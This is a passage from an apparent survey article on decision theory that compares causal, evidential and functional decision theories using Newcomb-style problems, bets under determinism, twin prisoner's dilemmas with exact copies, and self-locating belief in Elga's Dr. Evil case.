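Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem should see no reason to pay, because the free envelope leaves her $20 better off in every column. Someone who avoids the boxes in the Frustrater should avoid them here too. So Borchert and Spencer think someone with both preferences should take the free envelope.

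Neither theory recommends taking the free envelope. EDT values a box at $0, the free envelope at $40 and paying at $60, so under EDT you should pay. Under CDT, the better box is always worth at least $60 more than the free envelope. Some philosophers have suggested giving each theory some weight and choosing the act with the best average, but the free envelope still never comes out best. Paying beats it if EDT has more than half the weight, and one of the boxes beats it otherwise.

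Gallow's theory recommends the envelope in the original Frustrater, where the envelope's degree of ratifiability compared with a box is 40 − 50 = −10 and the box's is 0 − 40 = −40. When the boxes hold $200, the envelope's degree falls to 40 − 100 = −60, so the theory recommends a box. Borchert and Spencer find this implausible because doubling the money doesn't make the boxes less frustrating. A theory Spencer published in 2021 recommends the envelope in that case, but it recommends paying the $20 in the combined problem.

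Someone with both preferences could deny that they carry over to the combined problem. Each seems sound when there are only two kinds of option, but the combined problem has three, and preferences between pairs don't always lead to a sensible choice among all the options. She would then have to say which option is better than the free envelope, though. If she chooses a box, she expects to leave with nothing, and if she pays, she spends $20 on an envelope she could have had for free.

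## Does the theory fail if the laws of nature are deterministic?

Most of the problems so far depend on a kind of predictor that nobody has ever encountered. Arif Ahmed has found similar problems that need only deterministic laws of nature. Laws are *deterministic* if, together with the complete state of the world at any one time, they settle its state at every other time. Many philosophers think that our world may have deterministic laws and that people would still make free choices if it did.

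Suppose that determinism is true and you have just kept your hand down. The state of the world a century ago, together with the laws, guaranteed that you would. So if you had raised your hand, either the world would have been different a century ago or something would have violated the laws. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* traces CDT's trouble to this consequence of the standard theory of counterfactuals. Lewis preferred to allow a violation of the laws. On his account, the nearest world in which you raise your hand matches ours until shortly before you do so, when a small "miracle" occurs, such as an extra neuron firing. Cian Dorr and others keep the laws and let the past differ all the way back, perhaps only slightly. Both answers conflict with the causal theorist's view that you can't influence the past or the laws and should therefore hold both fixed when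 you choose.

### A bet on the past

In the manuscript *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed imagines that Billy offers Suzie a choice of bets. Suzie is certain that determinism is true. Let B be the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that Suzie will now lower her hand. She bets on B whatever she does, but at different odds:

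| | B is true | B is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | $10 | −$1 |
| Lower hand | $1 | −$10 |

Suzie can't influence what the world was like in 10 million BC. If her credence in B is b, CDT therefore gives:

- raising: 10b − (1 − b) = 11b − 1
- lowering: b − 10(1 − b) = 11b − 10

Raising her hand is better by $9 whether B is true or false. But if she raises it, B is false and she loses $1, whereas if she lowers it, B is true and she wins $1. She knows this in advance, so CDT recommends a bet she is certain to lose over one she is certain to win.

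Keeping the laws fixed instead of the past doesn't solve the problem. If Suzie supposes that the past would have been different, she will lower her hand in Ahmed's case. But Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, changes the bet so that B is the proposition that the laws, whatever they are, and the *actual* state of the world yesterday together guarantee that she lowers her hand. If she holds the laws fixed, she must use the same credence in B for both acts. The calculation then gives the same result as before, and she again takes the losing bet.

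Ahmed argues that CDT does not let Suzie ignore the two outcomes that can't happen and compare only a loss of $1 for raising her hand with a gain of $1 for lowering it. Before she decides, she has some credence in B, and CDT uses that credence to evaluate raising her hand, so it must give some weight to winning $10. Price's account of causation might help, because it implies that her choice influences the distant past. But if determinism is true, every act would then influence all the past events that determined it, and Ahmed doubts that a theory with this result is about causation at all.

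A committed two-boxer can accept the verdict, because the table has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, and someone who loses $1 by raising her hand would have lost $10 by lowering it. But Ahmed reports that everyone he asked, in seminars and in pubs, preferred to lower the hand. This included causal theorists, who insisted that their theory must agree. The evidence is informal, but two-boxers' intuitions about Newcomb's problem are usually much firmer than their intuitions here. Suzie is also more realistic than someone who believes in a supernatural predictor, since plenty of sensible people are determinists.

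Ahmed also gives a version with chancy laws, in which it is only 80% likely that a proposition about the past is true if and only if Suzie lowers her hand. If the proposition is true, raising her hand gains $3 and lowering it gains $1. If it is false, raising loses $1 and lowering loses $3. CDT still recommends raising, which loses 20 cents on average, while lowering gains 20 cents. This version is less persuasive because it looks like an ordinary Newcomb problem with a fairly good predictor, which two-boxers already have an answer to.

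### A bet on the laws

In Ahmed's other, simpler bet, you are a scientist with excellent evidence for a deterministic system of laws, L. You must affirm or deny L, and you care only about being right. Obviously you should affirm it. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, show why Gibbard and Harper's formula, combined with Lewis's account of counterfactuals, nevertheless permits you to deny it.

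Suppose you affirm L and L is true. The past and L together guaranteed that you would affirm it. If you had denied it, the past would have been the same, so L would have been false and your denial would have been correct.

Now suppose you deny L, but would have been right to affirm it. In the nearest world where you affirm it, L is true and the past is the same as ours, so L and our past together guarantee that you affirm it. But in our world you deny it, so L is false here and your denial is correct.

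Either way, if you would be right in affirming L, you would also be right in denying it. So your credence that you would be right if you denied L must be at least as high as your credence that you would be right if you affirmed it. Causal decision theory therefore permits you to deny Newtonian physics, however good your evidence for it.

### Elga's proof

In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) proves that a causal theorist can't avoid both results by finding a better account of counterfactuals, as long as the resulting theory is of a very general kind he calls *suppositional*. Such a theory adjusts your credences on the supposition that you do an act, then values the act by its expected value under the new credences. EDT adjusts them by conditioning, and the theories of Gibbard and Harper, Skyrms, Lewis and Joyce each have their own method. Elga assumes only that the new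 credences obey the laws of probability, that you are certain of the act you are supposing, and that the same method of supposing applies in both of his problems.

Let D be a deterministic theory that you are more than 50% confident is true. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that you now raise your hand. If D is true and you raise your hand, H must be true. If D is true and you don't, H must be false. The credences you get by supposing each act therefore have this form:

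| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppose you raise it | a | b | 0 | c |
| Suppose you don't | 0 | d | e | f |

In the first problem, raising your hand affirms D, keeping it down denies D, and only being right matters. Raising it is worth a, and keeping it down is worth d + f. If you should affirm D, a must be greater than d + f.

The second problem is a version of Newcomb's problem. You get a large prize M if H is true, and a small bonus T if you keep your hand down. Raising it is worth M(a + b), and keeping it down is worth Md + T. A two-boxer should keep her hand down however large M is compared with T, so a + b, and therefore a, can't be greater than d. But the first problem required a to be greater than d + f, and f can't be negative, so no suppositional theory gives both answers.

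The difficulty arises because an agent who is more than 50% confident in D can't hold her credences in both H and D fixed when supposing each act. If supposing either act leaves her credence in H unchanged, then a + b = d. If it also leaves her credence in D unchanged, that credence is a, and a = e. The second row must add up to 1, so 2a + b + f = 1. Since b and f can't be negative, a is at most 1/2.

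Elga concludes that a causal theorist must give up one of three things: the requirement to affirm a deterministic theory you believe, the requirement to two-box in every problem of this form, or suppositional theories. He finds all three so plausible that he declines to choose. Wedgwood's benchmark theory is not suppositional and keeps both requirements, but it has the difficulties with irrelevant options described earlier. One could also hold the laws fixed in the first problem and the past fixed in the second, but Elga thinks it isn't obvious how this would work in general, especially for a choice that combines the two problems.

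### Choosing as if determinism were false

Joyce replied in a 2016 review of Ahmed's book. According to Kment, Joyce argues that if a deterministic theory is true, only one of your apparent options is open to you, so you aren't really facing a choice. You should therefore evaluate your options assuming the theory is false, even if you are confident that it is true. In a version of the bet on the past where Suzie isn't certain of determinism, this means she should raise her hand. Joyce keeps the two-boxer's dominance reasoning, though Elga more cautiously reads him as denying that it applies to such bets.

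Kment objects with another bet, in which you are almost certain that determinism is true. Betting on determinism wins $1,000,000 if you are right and costs nothing if you are wrong. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 if it is false. If you ignore the possibility that determinism is true, you will bet against it, risking $1,000,000 to win $1. This seems a decisive objection to the general rule. Joyce's reply also gives no advice to someone who is certain of determinism.

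### Laws as predictors

Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, questions whether you would act on the same credences in both of Elga's problems. She treats the laws as a very accurate predictor. As you lean towards an act, you become more confident that the laws and the past predicted it, just as the man leaving for Aleppo becomes more confident that Aleppo is written in Death's book. Which act you lean towards depends on the prizes. You may therefore start both problems with the same credences but become increasingly sure that H is true and raise your hand in the first, and become increasingly sure that H is false and keep your hand down in the second.

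Elga could offer both bets at once. Fusco answers that this is a new problem, in which the payoffs are added together. Suppose you get $1,000 for keeping your hand down, and a further prize if you are right about D. If that prize is only $100, you should keep your hand down, as in any Newcomb problem. If it is $2,000, keeping your hand down no longer dominates, and she allows you to raise it.

Fusco's theory still recommends two-boxing in every Newcomb problem, but changing credences can't be the whole solution, because Elga's table applies to your credences at the end of deliberation as well as at the start. If supposing an act never changes your credence in H, then a + b = d, so a can't be greater than d + f and affirming D is never better than denying it. Affirming D can be better only if you let the past vary when you bet on the laws. Fusco assumes as little as possible about supposing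 and doesn't explain when this is allowed. Her reply doesn't help Suzie either, because raising her hand is better by $9 at every credence in B, so she will take the losing bet however long she deliberates.

### Leaving out what the laws forbid

Sandgren and Williamson (2020) propose *Selective Causal Decision Theory* in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*. In this theory, you give no weight to an outcome if you know that it would break the actual laws. You then scale up your credences in the remaining possibilities and calculate as usual. They think it would be wishful for Suzie to act on the claim that she would win $10 if she raised her hand, even if the claim is true, because she knows that the laws rule out that outcome. Raising her hand is therefore worth −$1 and lowering it is worth $1.

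In an ordinary Newcomb problem, even someone who believes in determinism doesn't know which outcomes would break the laws, so she ignores none of them and takes both boxes. But Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that the theory can recommend two-boxing in every version. If you know that the laws guarantee a correct prediction, the rule seems to leave only two outcomes, $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both.

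The rule also misses some bad bets. In an example from Kment, someone tossed a coin yesterday that had a 60% chance of landing tails. Let B be true if the past and the actual laws guarantee that you keep your hand down. If you raise your hand, you win $1 if B is true or the coin landed heads. If you keep it down, you win $1 if B is true and the coin landed tails. The laws allow you to win or lose whichever you do, so the rule excludes nothing. With credence b in B, raising your hand is worth 0.6b + 0.4 and keeping it down is worth only 0.6b. But B is false if you raise your hand, so you win only 40% of the time if you raise it and 60% if you keep it down.

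Selective Causal Decision Theory doesn't solve the bet on the laws, so Williamson and Sandgren offer two further amendments. You could consider *impossible worlds*, in which the laws and the past stay the same but you do what they rule out. You would then be right to affirm L exactly when L is true. Alternatively, you could take the bet to be about whether L is true in the *actual* world, which doesn't change when you imagine acting differently. The first amendment requires a new theory of counterfactuals. The second fails if the terms of the bet exclude this interpretation, in which case they deny that you have a genuine decision to make.

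### When the past already settles your choice

Kment offers a single solution to both bets. The *unaffected facts* are those your decision doesn't causally influence, including the laws and, if there is no backward causation, the past. Kment says you should evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all of them. For Suzie, raising her hand is compatible with these facts only if B is false, and lowering it only if B is true, so she should lower it.

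This theory agrees with EDT if you are certain that the unaffected facts settle what you will do, and with CDT if you are certain that they don't. If you are unsure, it takes a weighted average of the two, so it recommends two-boxing only in some cases. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and you have credence 0.5 that the million is there. If you are certain that the unaffected facts don't settle your choice, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. If you are certain that they do, the values are $990,000 and $11,000.

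Kment discusses the objection that this change is too abrupt, since you should still take both boxes if you are certain that the past gives one of your acts a 99.99% chance without guaranteeing it. He replies that your credence about the box, on the assumption that an act is compatible with the facts, changes just as abruptly. But the evidential part can also determine what you should do very easily. If the figures are otherwise the same and you are equally likely to take one box or two, even a 0.3% credence that the facts settle your choice is enough to make one-boxing better, and few two-boxers could have a lower credence in determinism than that.

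The theory sometimes recommends denying laws you believe in, too. In one of Kment's examples, you have these credences:

- 60% that L is true and, with the past, guarantees that you deny it
- 10% that L is true and, with the past, guarantees that you affirm it
- 30% that L is false and nothing guarantees either act

To evaluate affirming L, you exclude the first possibility, so your credence in L becomes 0.1/0.4 = 1/4. To evaluate denying L, you exclude the second, so your credence that L is false becomes 0.3/0.9 = 1/3. Kment therefore tells you to deny a theory that you are 70% sure is true. He finds this plausible on reflection. But in his example your choice gives you no evidence about L, so you should expect to be right 70% of the time if you affirm L and 30% if you deny it.

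### Why exact copies raise the same problem

Schwarz, in *Decision-making under determinism* (2014), imagines that your twin faced a similar decision yesterday and raised their arm. Your choice may be evidence about what the twin did, but you can't influence the twin's action, so you should hold it fixed. You should also hold the laws of nature fixed.

If your twin is an exact copy, such as a second run of the same computer program, holding its act fixed may leave you nothing to choose. Suppose you and the copy start in the same state, receive the same inputs and follow the same deterministic laws. Then fixing the copy's act also fixes yours. You could act differently from the copy only if the laws were broken in your case but not in the copy's, or if the two of you had different pasts. If the laws hold and you both started in the same, slightly different state, the copy's act changes along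 with yours.

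## Should you cooperate with an exact copy of yourself?

The problem of the exact copy began as a problem about people who merely think alike. You and your twin sit in separate rooms, and each of you can cooperate or defect. Each of you cares only about your own payoff. Yours are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 2 |

In the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, your twin faces the same table with the roles swapped. Defecting gives you 2 more than cooperating, whatever your twin does, but if you both defect, you each get 2 instead of the 3 you would each get if you both cooperated.

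Let q be your credence that your twin will cooperate. Nothing you do affects what happens in the other room, so under CDT you use q to evaluate both acts:

- cooperating: 3q + 0 × (1 − q) = 3q
- defecting: 5q + 2 × (1 − q) = 3q + 2

You should therefore defect, whatever q is. Further deliberation doesn't change this, because defecting is ratifiable. If you are about to defect and are sure your twin will too, defecting is worth 2 and cooperating is worth 0.

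Under EDT, what matters is r, your credence that your twin will do the same as you, whichever act you choose:

- cooperating: 3r + 0 × (1 − r) = 3r
- defecting: 2r + 5 × (1 − r) = 5 − 3r

Cooperating is better only if r is greater than 5/6. If you are certain of a match, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 2.

### Two Newcomb problems side by side

This disagreement looks like the one about Newcomb's boxes, and Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that it is the same one. He gives the prisoners Newcomb's prizes. Each can take $1,000 or leave it, and each gets $1,000,000 if the other leaves the thousand. Your situation is then as follows:

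1. You can take a thousand dollars or leave it.
2. You may also get a million, but nothing you do now affects whether you get it.
3. You get the million if and only if the other prisoner leaves her thousand.

Newcomb's problem differs only in the third condition, where you get the million if and only if a predictor foresaw that you would leave the thousand. Lewis removes this difference in stages. The prediction doesn't have to come before your choice, as long as you can't influence it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, if the million depends on some process from which a person *could* predict your choice. One excellent process is to build a replica of you, put it in a replica of your situation and see what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. It could also be a fairly poor replica, and the easiest kind to find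 is another person in your position, such as the other prisoner.

The table above has the same structure. You get 2 for defecting and a further 3 if your twin cooperates, so the 2 corresponds to the thousand and the 3 to the million. Lewis shows that if the small prize is worth a fraction f of the large one, the two theories disagree whenever the average probability of a match is above (1 + f)/2. With f = 2/3, the threshold is the 5/6 calculated above. With Newcomb's prizes, it is again 0.5005, so someone only slightly like you could be a good enough replica for the theories to disagree. Lewis used this to answer people who refuse to have intuitions about far-fetched cases, because prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life".

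José Luis Bermúdez objects that treating the dilemma this way removes the outcomes that make it puzzling, in which one prisoner cooperates and the other defects. This isn't a serious problem when r is only a little above 5/6, because the prisoners will still choose differently almost one time in six. But if your twin is certain to match you, those outcomes do disappear, and some philosophers think CDT's advice is then indefensible.

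### Two runs of one program

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds an example of this kind the most convincing argument against CDT. Suppose you are a deterministic computer program that wants money only for itself. Someone copies you onto a distant computer and gives both programs identical inputs, including a simulated room with a whiteboard and markers. Each of you can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for yourself.

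Unless one of the computers malfunctions, your copy will do exactly what you do. If you want a particular sentence to appear on its whiteboard, you only have to write it on yours. If someone offered you ten million dollars to make the two whiteboards different, you would fail. So Carlsmith thinks that you are really choosing between a million dollars and a thousand, and that taking the thousand would be crazy. In his view, you control what your copy does without causing it, since the computers can be so far apart that no signal could pass between them in time.

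He also objects to the figures CDT uses. Suppose you are 99% confident that your copy will take the thousand. CDT values sending the million at $10,000 and taking the thousand at $11,000, even though you know you will receive neither amount.

The causal theorist replies that these figures are averages over what your copy might already be doing, not forecasts of what you will receive, and that what matters is that taking the thousand is worth $1,000 more in each case. Becoming certain that your copy will match you gives you better evidence about its act but no more influence over it. Lewis would defect however certain he was of a match. Howard Sobel and James Joyce, who published on the question in 2007, defend the same position.

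Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, anticipated much of Carlsmith's case. He imagines playing against a computer replica that appears on a screen. He tests it by biting his tongue while waving his arms, and it does the same. If they both confess, he gets a thousand minutes of freedom, and if neither does, he gets a million. He thinks the dominance argument for confessing goes wrong by treating the two choices as disconnected. If an actor were trying to imitate you instead, confessing would still look better in each column of the payoff table, but you should obviously not confess.

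This shows that the table alone can't settle the matter. The causal theorist agrees, because her argument also assumes that you don't influence which column you are in. That assumption is false for the actor, who watches and copies you, but true for the replica. Leslie needs to show that being able to guarantee a result is as good as being able to cause it. His main evidence is that if you want your double to throw a stone, you only have to throw one yourself. He accepts that your double guarantees your throw just as much as you guarantee his. Your control over the stone, by contrast, goes only one way.

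A harder question for the causal theorist is what would have happened if you had acted differently. Suppose you and your copy both defect. On Lewis's account, it would have taken a small miracle for you alone to cooperate, and in a computer a miracle amounts to a malfunction. CDT therefore seems to base its advice to a program on what would happen if the program's own hardware failed and its copy's didn't. The causal theorist can fairly answer that determinism raises this difficulty for every choice, with or without a copy. But the supposition matters more when there is a copy, because the outcome then depends on whether the copy's hardware fails in the same way. When you choose between tea and coffee, nothing you care about depends on whether another machine fails too.

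### Who is in control?

Nate Soares agrees that you should cooperate but thinks Carlsmith has misdescribed the control involved. Suppose two people play a *stag hunt*, a game in which they do best by hunting a stag together, though each could safely catch a hare alone. They both do the same short calculation and both hunt the stag. On his view, the calculation determines what both players do, without either player controlling the other.

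These two people would probably draw different pictures if each were asked to draw one that would make a child laugh, because a drawing depends on much more of a person than a simple calculation does. An exact copy of you would draw the same picture as you. Soares thinks that in that case there is no further fact about which of the two is you. "You" refers to both, so when you act, you act in two places, without any mysterious control at a distance. He would say that his algorithm controls him. Carlsmith asked whether Soares didn't also control the algorithm's output, and suspected that they might only be disagreeing about which words to use.

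The disagreement affects how far the argument extends. If you need to control another person's every movement, the argument applies only to exact copies, but if a shared calculation is enough, it can also give two people with little else in common a reason to cooperate. Soares's view also makes it unclear whose payoff a selfish program should care about, and a causal theorist who doesn't know which copy she is may have her own reasons to cooperate.

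### A decision that causes both acts

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, tries to justify one-boxing without giving up CDT. He had defended two-boxing since 1976, but came to think it self-pitying for a theorist of rationality to complain that irrationality gets rewarded. His solution is to separate an act from the decision to do it. He counts the beliefs and desires that lead to an intention as part of the decision, and holds that a decision can have effects other than the act.

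He explains this with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. She will check your intention with a brain scanner, and whether you actually drink doesn't affect the payment. By noon the scan will be over and you will have no reason to drink. If you know this tonight, it is hard to see how you could intend to drink.

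Spohn answers that you should make a real decision before midnight, which includes refusing to reconsider it. The scanner detects that decision, which gets you the money, and the same decision leads you to drink the toxin tomorrow and become ill. The money is worth more to you than avoiding the illness. If you leave the decision out of the causal diagram, Spohn says, you should draw an arrow from the drinking back to the scan. This arrow represents the common cause of the two events, not backward causation.

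Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. He takes your decision itself to be the common cause of your act and the prediction, whereas Eells's tickle defence traced the decision and the prediction to some earlier cause. On this view, you should decide to take one box, because that decision causes the million to be there.

He says this is still CDT because he continues to ignore correlations that don't come from the decision. In the story of the smoking gene, he would still tell you to smoke. But if the desire to smoke caused cancer by some route other than smoking, he thinks you should neither want to smoke nor do it.

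Spohn admits that his account has a weak point, because in the usual story you hear about the boxes only after the predictor has finished. He has to say that you were already committed to taking one box, simply by being rational, and that deliberating only reveals this commitment. He compares this commitment to your belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which you held before anyone asked you.

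The same weakness matters more when there are two copies. If you decided to cooperate before the copying, your decision helps cause what both copies do, and ordinary CDT could have recommended it at the time. But if the copies first hear about the game afterwards, there are two decisions, one in each computer. Yours has no effect on the other computer, so it can't be the common cause of both acts. Spohn argues in *Dependency Equilibria* that mutual cooperation can be fully rational even if the players meet only once. But to apply his 2012 model to the copies, he would have to trace their choices to a commitment that existed before the copying.

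*Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* replies to Spohn by adding non-causal knowledge to the causal diagram, and also concludes that you should take one box. This seems more promising for copies. You know that the two computers are running the same program on the same input, so you can infer that their outputs will match without knowing of any influence between them.

### Choosing the output of a procedure

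Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an approach of this kind, *timeless decision theory*, in 2010. He replaced Spohn's decision with the output of the agent's computation. The same computation can take place in many heads and at many times, whereas a decision happens in a particular head at a particular time. You choose as if you were determining the computation's output, and therefore everything that depends on that output. Yudkowsky and Soares later developed this idea into functional decision theory (FDT).

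*Functional Decision Theory* illustrates *subjunctive dependence* with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work, they will give 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, even if they have different designs and no common history, because their displays subjunctively depend on the same function. If both calculators also happen to be pink, their colours don't depend on each other in this way. If one had been green, the other would still have been pink.

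An FDT agent needs a set of credences P, a diagram G of how things depend on one another, and her observations x. For each act a, she calculates

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)),

which is the expected value V after an intervention that sets the output of her decision function to a. She then does the act with the highest value. Under CDT, she would set her physical act instead. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, she reasons as follows:

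1. She draws arrows from the function's output to her own act and to her twin's, since both of them compute it.
2. She sets the output to "cooperate". Both acts change, and she gets 3.
3. She sets the output to "defect". Both acts change again, and she gets 2.
4. She cooperates.

If her choice had affected only her own act, her twin's act would have stayed the same, and defecting would have been better by 2. Yudkowsky and Soares think imagining this is like imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336.

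Schwarz denies that causal theorists imagine this. He says that when they ask what would happen if you took one box, they suppose that your decision function outputs one-boxing. This is a good reply for a predictor who might be wrong. It is less helpful for an exact copy, because if the function you both run outputs cooperation, the copy should cooperate too. To keep the copy's act fixed, Schwarz would have to suppose that you ran a different function from your copy, which is possible but would mean that you were no longer copies.

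### The case for FDT

EDT also recommends cooperating with an exact copy, so Levinstein and Soares need other cases to show why FDT is better. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, they use a blackmail letter. There is a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. She writes that she has sent you the letter if and only if exactly one of these is the case:

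- You have no termites, and you will pay her $1,000 when you receive the letter.
- You have termites, and you will not pay.

Once you have the letter, you have no termites if you pay and you do have them if you refuse, so under EDT you should pay. But your decision procedure affects only when letters arrive, not whether there are termites. If the probability of termites is t, someone who refuses loses $1,000,000 × t on average. Someone who pays loses that plus an average of $1,000 × (1 − t) to the predictor. Under both FDT and CDT, you should refuse.

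Levinstein and Soares conclude that EDT counts too many correlations and CDT too few. FDT counts a prediction of your choice but not a gene for smoking, which doesn't compute anything about you. Nozick asked for this kind of relevant difference when he compared the gene story with Newcomb's problem. FDT also avoids the difficulty with the man in Damascus who can pay 10 for a random device. If Death's predictions are perfect, choosing either city also determines where Death will be, so each city is worth nothing. The device is worth 40, so he should pay for it.

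Yudkowsky offers another reason to distinguish predictions from genes. Under CDT, you should commit to taking one box before the prediction is made, but you have no reason to commit to giving up smoking, because this would do nothing about the gene. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is simpler to act as you would have committed to act. But for the causal theorist, timing matters here as it did with the boxes, because a commitment would influence both copies only if you made it before the copying. She can advise you to commit before the copying without agreeing that, if you didn't, you should act as if you had.

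Acting as you would have bound yourself to act also sometimes means knowingly giving up money. Suppose you are dying in a desert, and a driver who is very good at detecting lies will rescue you only if you will pay her $1,000 in the city. According to both CDT and EDT, you shouldn't pay once you arrive. If you followed either theory, you would know this in advance, so you couldn't sincerely promise to pay, and she would leave you to die. According to FDT, you should pay. For the same reason, FDT implies that you should take only one box in Newcomb's problem when both are transparent and you can see the million.

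### Schwarz's objections

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz finds some of this advice insane. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay him $1, and you know that you will never be in such a situation again. Under FDT, you should not pay, because people who refuse are less likely to receive such threats. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so you can no longer avoid the threat. He admits that he can't prove this from premises Yudkowsky and Soares would accept.

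Schwarz also questions their claim that FDT agents do better. They may do better over a lifetime, partly because they face fewer threats, but among people who have already received a threat, those who pay do better. This is the same dispute about whom to compare as in the argument from riches. In the twin case, it is harder for him to find a comparison that favours defecting. Two copies who follow FDT get 3 each, and two who follow CDT get 2 each. A defector gets 5 only if the twin cooperates, and an exact copy of a defector also defects.

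Schwarz still thinks that a selfish twin should defect. He says that someone designing cooperative agents can change what the agents care about instead of their decision theory. Suppose you value your copy's payoff as much as your own. If your copy cooperates, cooperating is worth 6 to you and defecting is worth 5. If your copy defects, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting is worth 4. Under CDT, you should therefore cooperate whatever your copy does. Schwarz thinks evolution may have produced cooperation in this way. The suggestion works well for people, but it doesn't change the verdict in the original puzzle, where the twins care only about themselves.

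FDT can also require you to consider too many other people. In an example Schwarz calls Procreation, you know that having a child would make your life miserable. You also have reason to think your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT tells you to have the child. A reader objected that if all your earlier ancestors had been in the same position, the story could never have begun. Schwarz answered that he meant the connection with your father to be only probable. In that version, he sees no sense in which people who follow FDT do better than those who follow CDT.

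### What if the procedure returned something else?

To compare cooperating with defecting, an FDT agent has to suppose that her decision function gives an output it doesn't give. If the function returns "cooperate" for some input, that is a mathematical fact, so it is impossible for it to return "defect" for the same input. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general theory of how to reason from such impossible suppositions. They assume that the agent already has a diagram showing what depends on the function's output.

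Schwarz explains that this gap is serious because, in mathematics, anything follows from a contradiction. If impossible suppositions work the same way, your twin would have both defected and cooperated if your function had returned "defect". The new credences may also violate the laws of probability, because you would be supposing that the function doesn't return "cooperate" while still being certain of elementary arithmetic, which implies that it does.

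Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though that may be impossible. But mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true, and an FDT agent is in a similar position only while she is still working out what to do. Once she realises that FDT recommends cooperating, she has to consider an output that she knows to be impossible.

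Schwarz suggests a simpler supposition, that you are the kind of agent who cooperates in this problem. This is possible, since such agents exist, but it doesn't settle what your copy would do. Your copy will also be this kind of agent if you suppose that you were one before the copying, but not if you suppose that only you are different. A causal theorist will prefer the second supposition, so she can accept Schwarz's suggestion and still defect.

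### Which machines run the same procedure?

Levinstein and Soares also admit that FDT needs an account of when two algorithms are similar enough. Suppose your opponent is a machine that always cooperates. If you cooperate, your outputs match, but the machine would cooperate even if you defected, so you have no reason to cooperate with it. Two systems can therefore give the same output without running the same procedure. Requiring identical code would be too strict, because renaming a variable in your copy's code wouldn't change what it does.

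Small differences between the inputs cause a similar problem. Carlsmith imagines giving you a blue hat and your copy a red one. He thinks you would both very probably still make the same choice, and that you should take this into account. But under FDT's formula, you set your function's output for the input you received. Your copy received a different input, so its act depends on a different output. Schwarz asks whether you should hold the function's other outputs fixed when you suppose that one is different. If you should, then under FDT you should defect against a copy in a red hat. If you shouldn't, you need to know which other outputs would change, or you may choose an act because of its advantages in some other problem.

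The colour of a hat seems irrelevant to your reasoning, but other differences between what you and your copy see can be relevant. Suppose a light shows you that your copy has already chosen, and your copy saw no such light. Carlsmith points out that some people would start to reason differently when they saw it, thinking that their copy's choice is now settled and that they might as well defect. Whether you have a reason to cooperate then depends on whether you are that sort of person, which you may not know until you have decided.

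## How should you choose when you cannot tell which copy, or which occasion, you are?

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, you don't need to know which twin you are, because you both face the same payoffs. Which one you are matters when the original and the copy have different things at stake. Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* describes such a case. Dr. Evil is in an impregnable base on the moon, about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, sends him a message saying that it has created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the base. Dup's experiences are indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's, so Dup is reading the same message. The force will treat Dup well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him if he doesn't.

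Dr. Evil doesn't care what happens to a duplicate. But his duplicate, Dup, seems to have all the same evidence of being Dr. Evil, including the childhood memories, so Dr. Evil has to ask whether he is Dup.

A *self-locating belief* is a belief about who, where or when you are, rather than about what the world is like. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, illustrates the difference with John Perry's story of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library at Stanford. Lingens could read a book that tells his whole life story and names the aisle where Lingens is now standing. He still wouldn't know how to get out, because he doesn't know that he is Lingens. Philosophers represent what he is missing with *centred worlds*, each of which is a possible world together with a particular person and time in it.

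A dependency hypothesis has to include this information, because it describes what depends on the agent's own act. Dr. Evil has two to consider:

- I am Dr. Evil. If I carry on, my plan succeeds, and if I surrender, it fails.
- I am Dup. If I carry on, the force tortures me, and if I surrender, it treats me well.

Both can describe the same possible world. Let c be his credence that he is Dup. Suppose that carrying on is worth 10 to him if he is Dr. Evil and −100 if he is Dup, and that surrendering is worth 0 either way. Under CDT, carrying on is worth

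10(1 − c) − 100c = 10 − 110c.

If c is 1/2, that is −45, so he should surrender. He should surrender whenever c is above 1/11. The same holds under EDT, provided that his choice is no evidence about which of the two he is. His own act determines what happens to him, so it makes no difference whether the other one does the same.

### Elga's indifference principle

Elga argues that c should be exactly 1/2. His principle is that if two people in the same possible world are in indistinguishable states, and you know you are one of them, you should give equal credence to being each. The same applies to two indistinguishable moments in one person's life. Without the restriction to a single world, you would have to be as confident that you are a brain in a vat as that you are an ordinary person, which Elga calls absurd.

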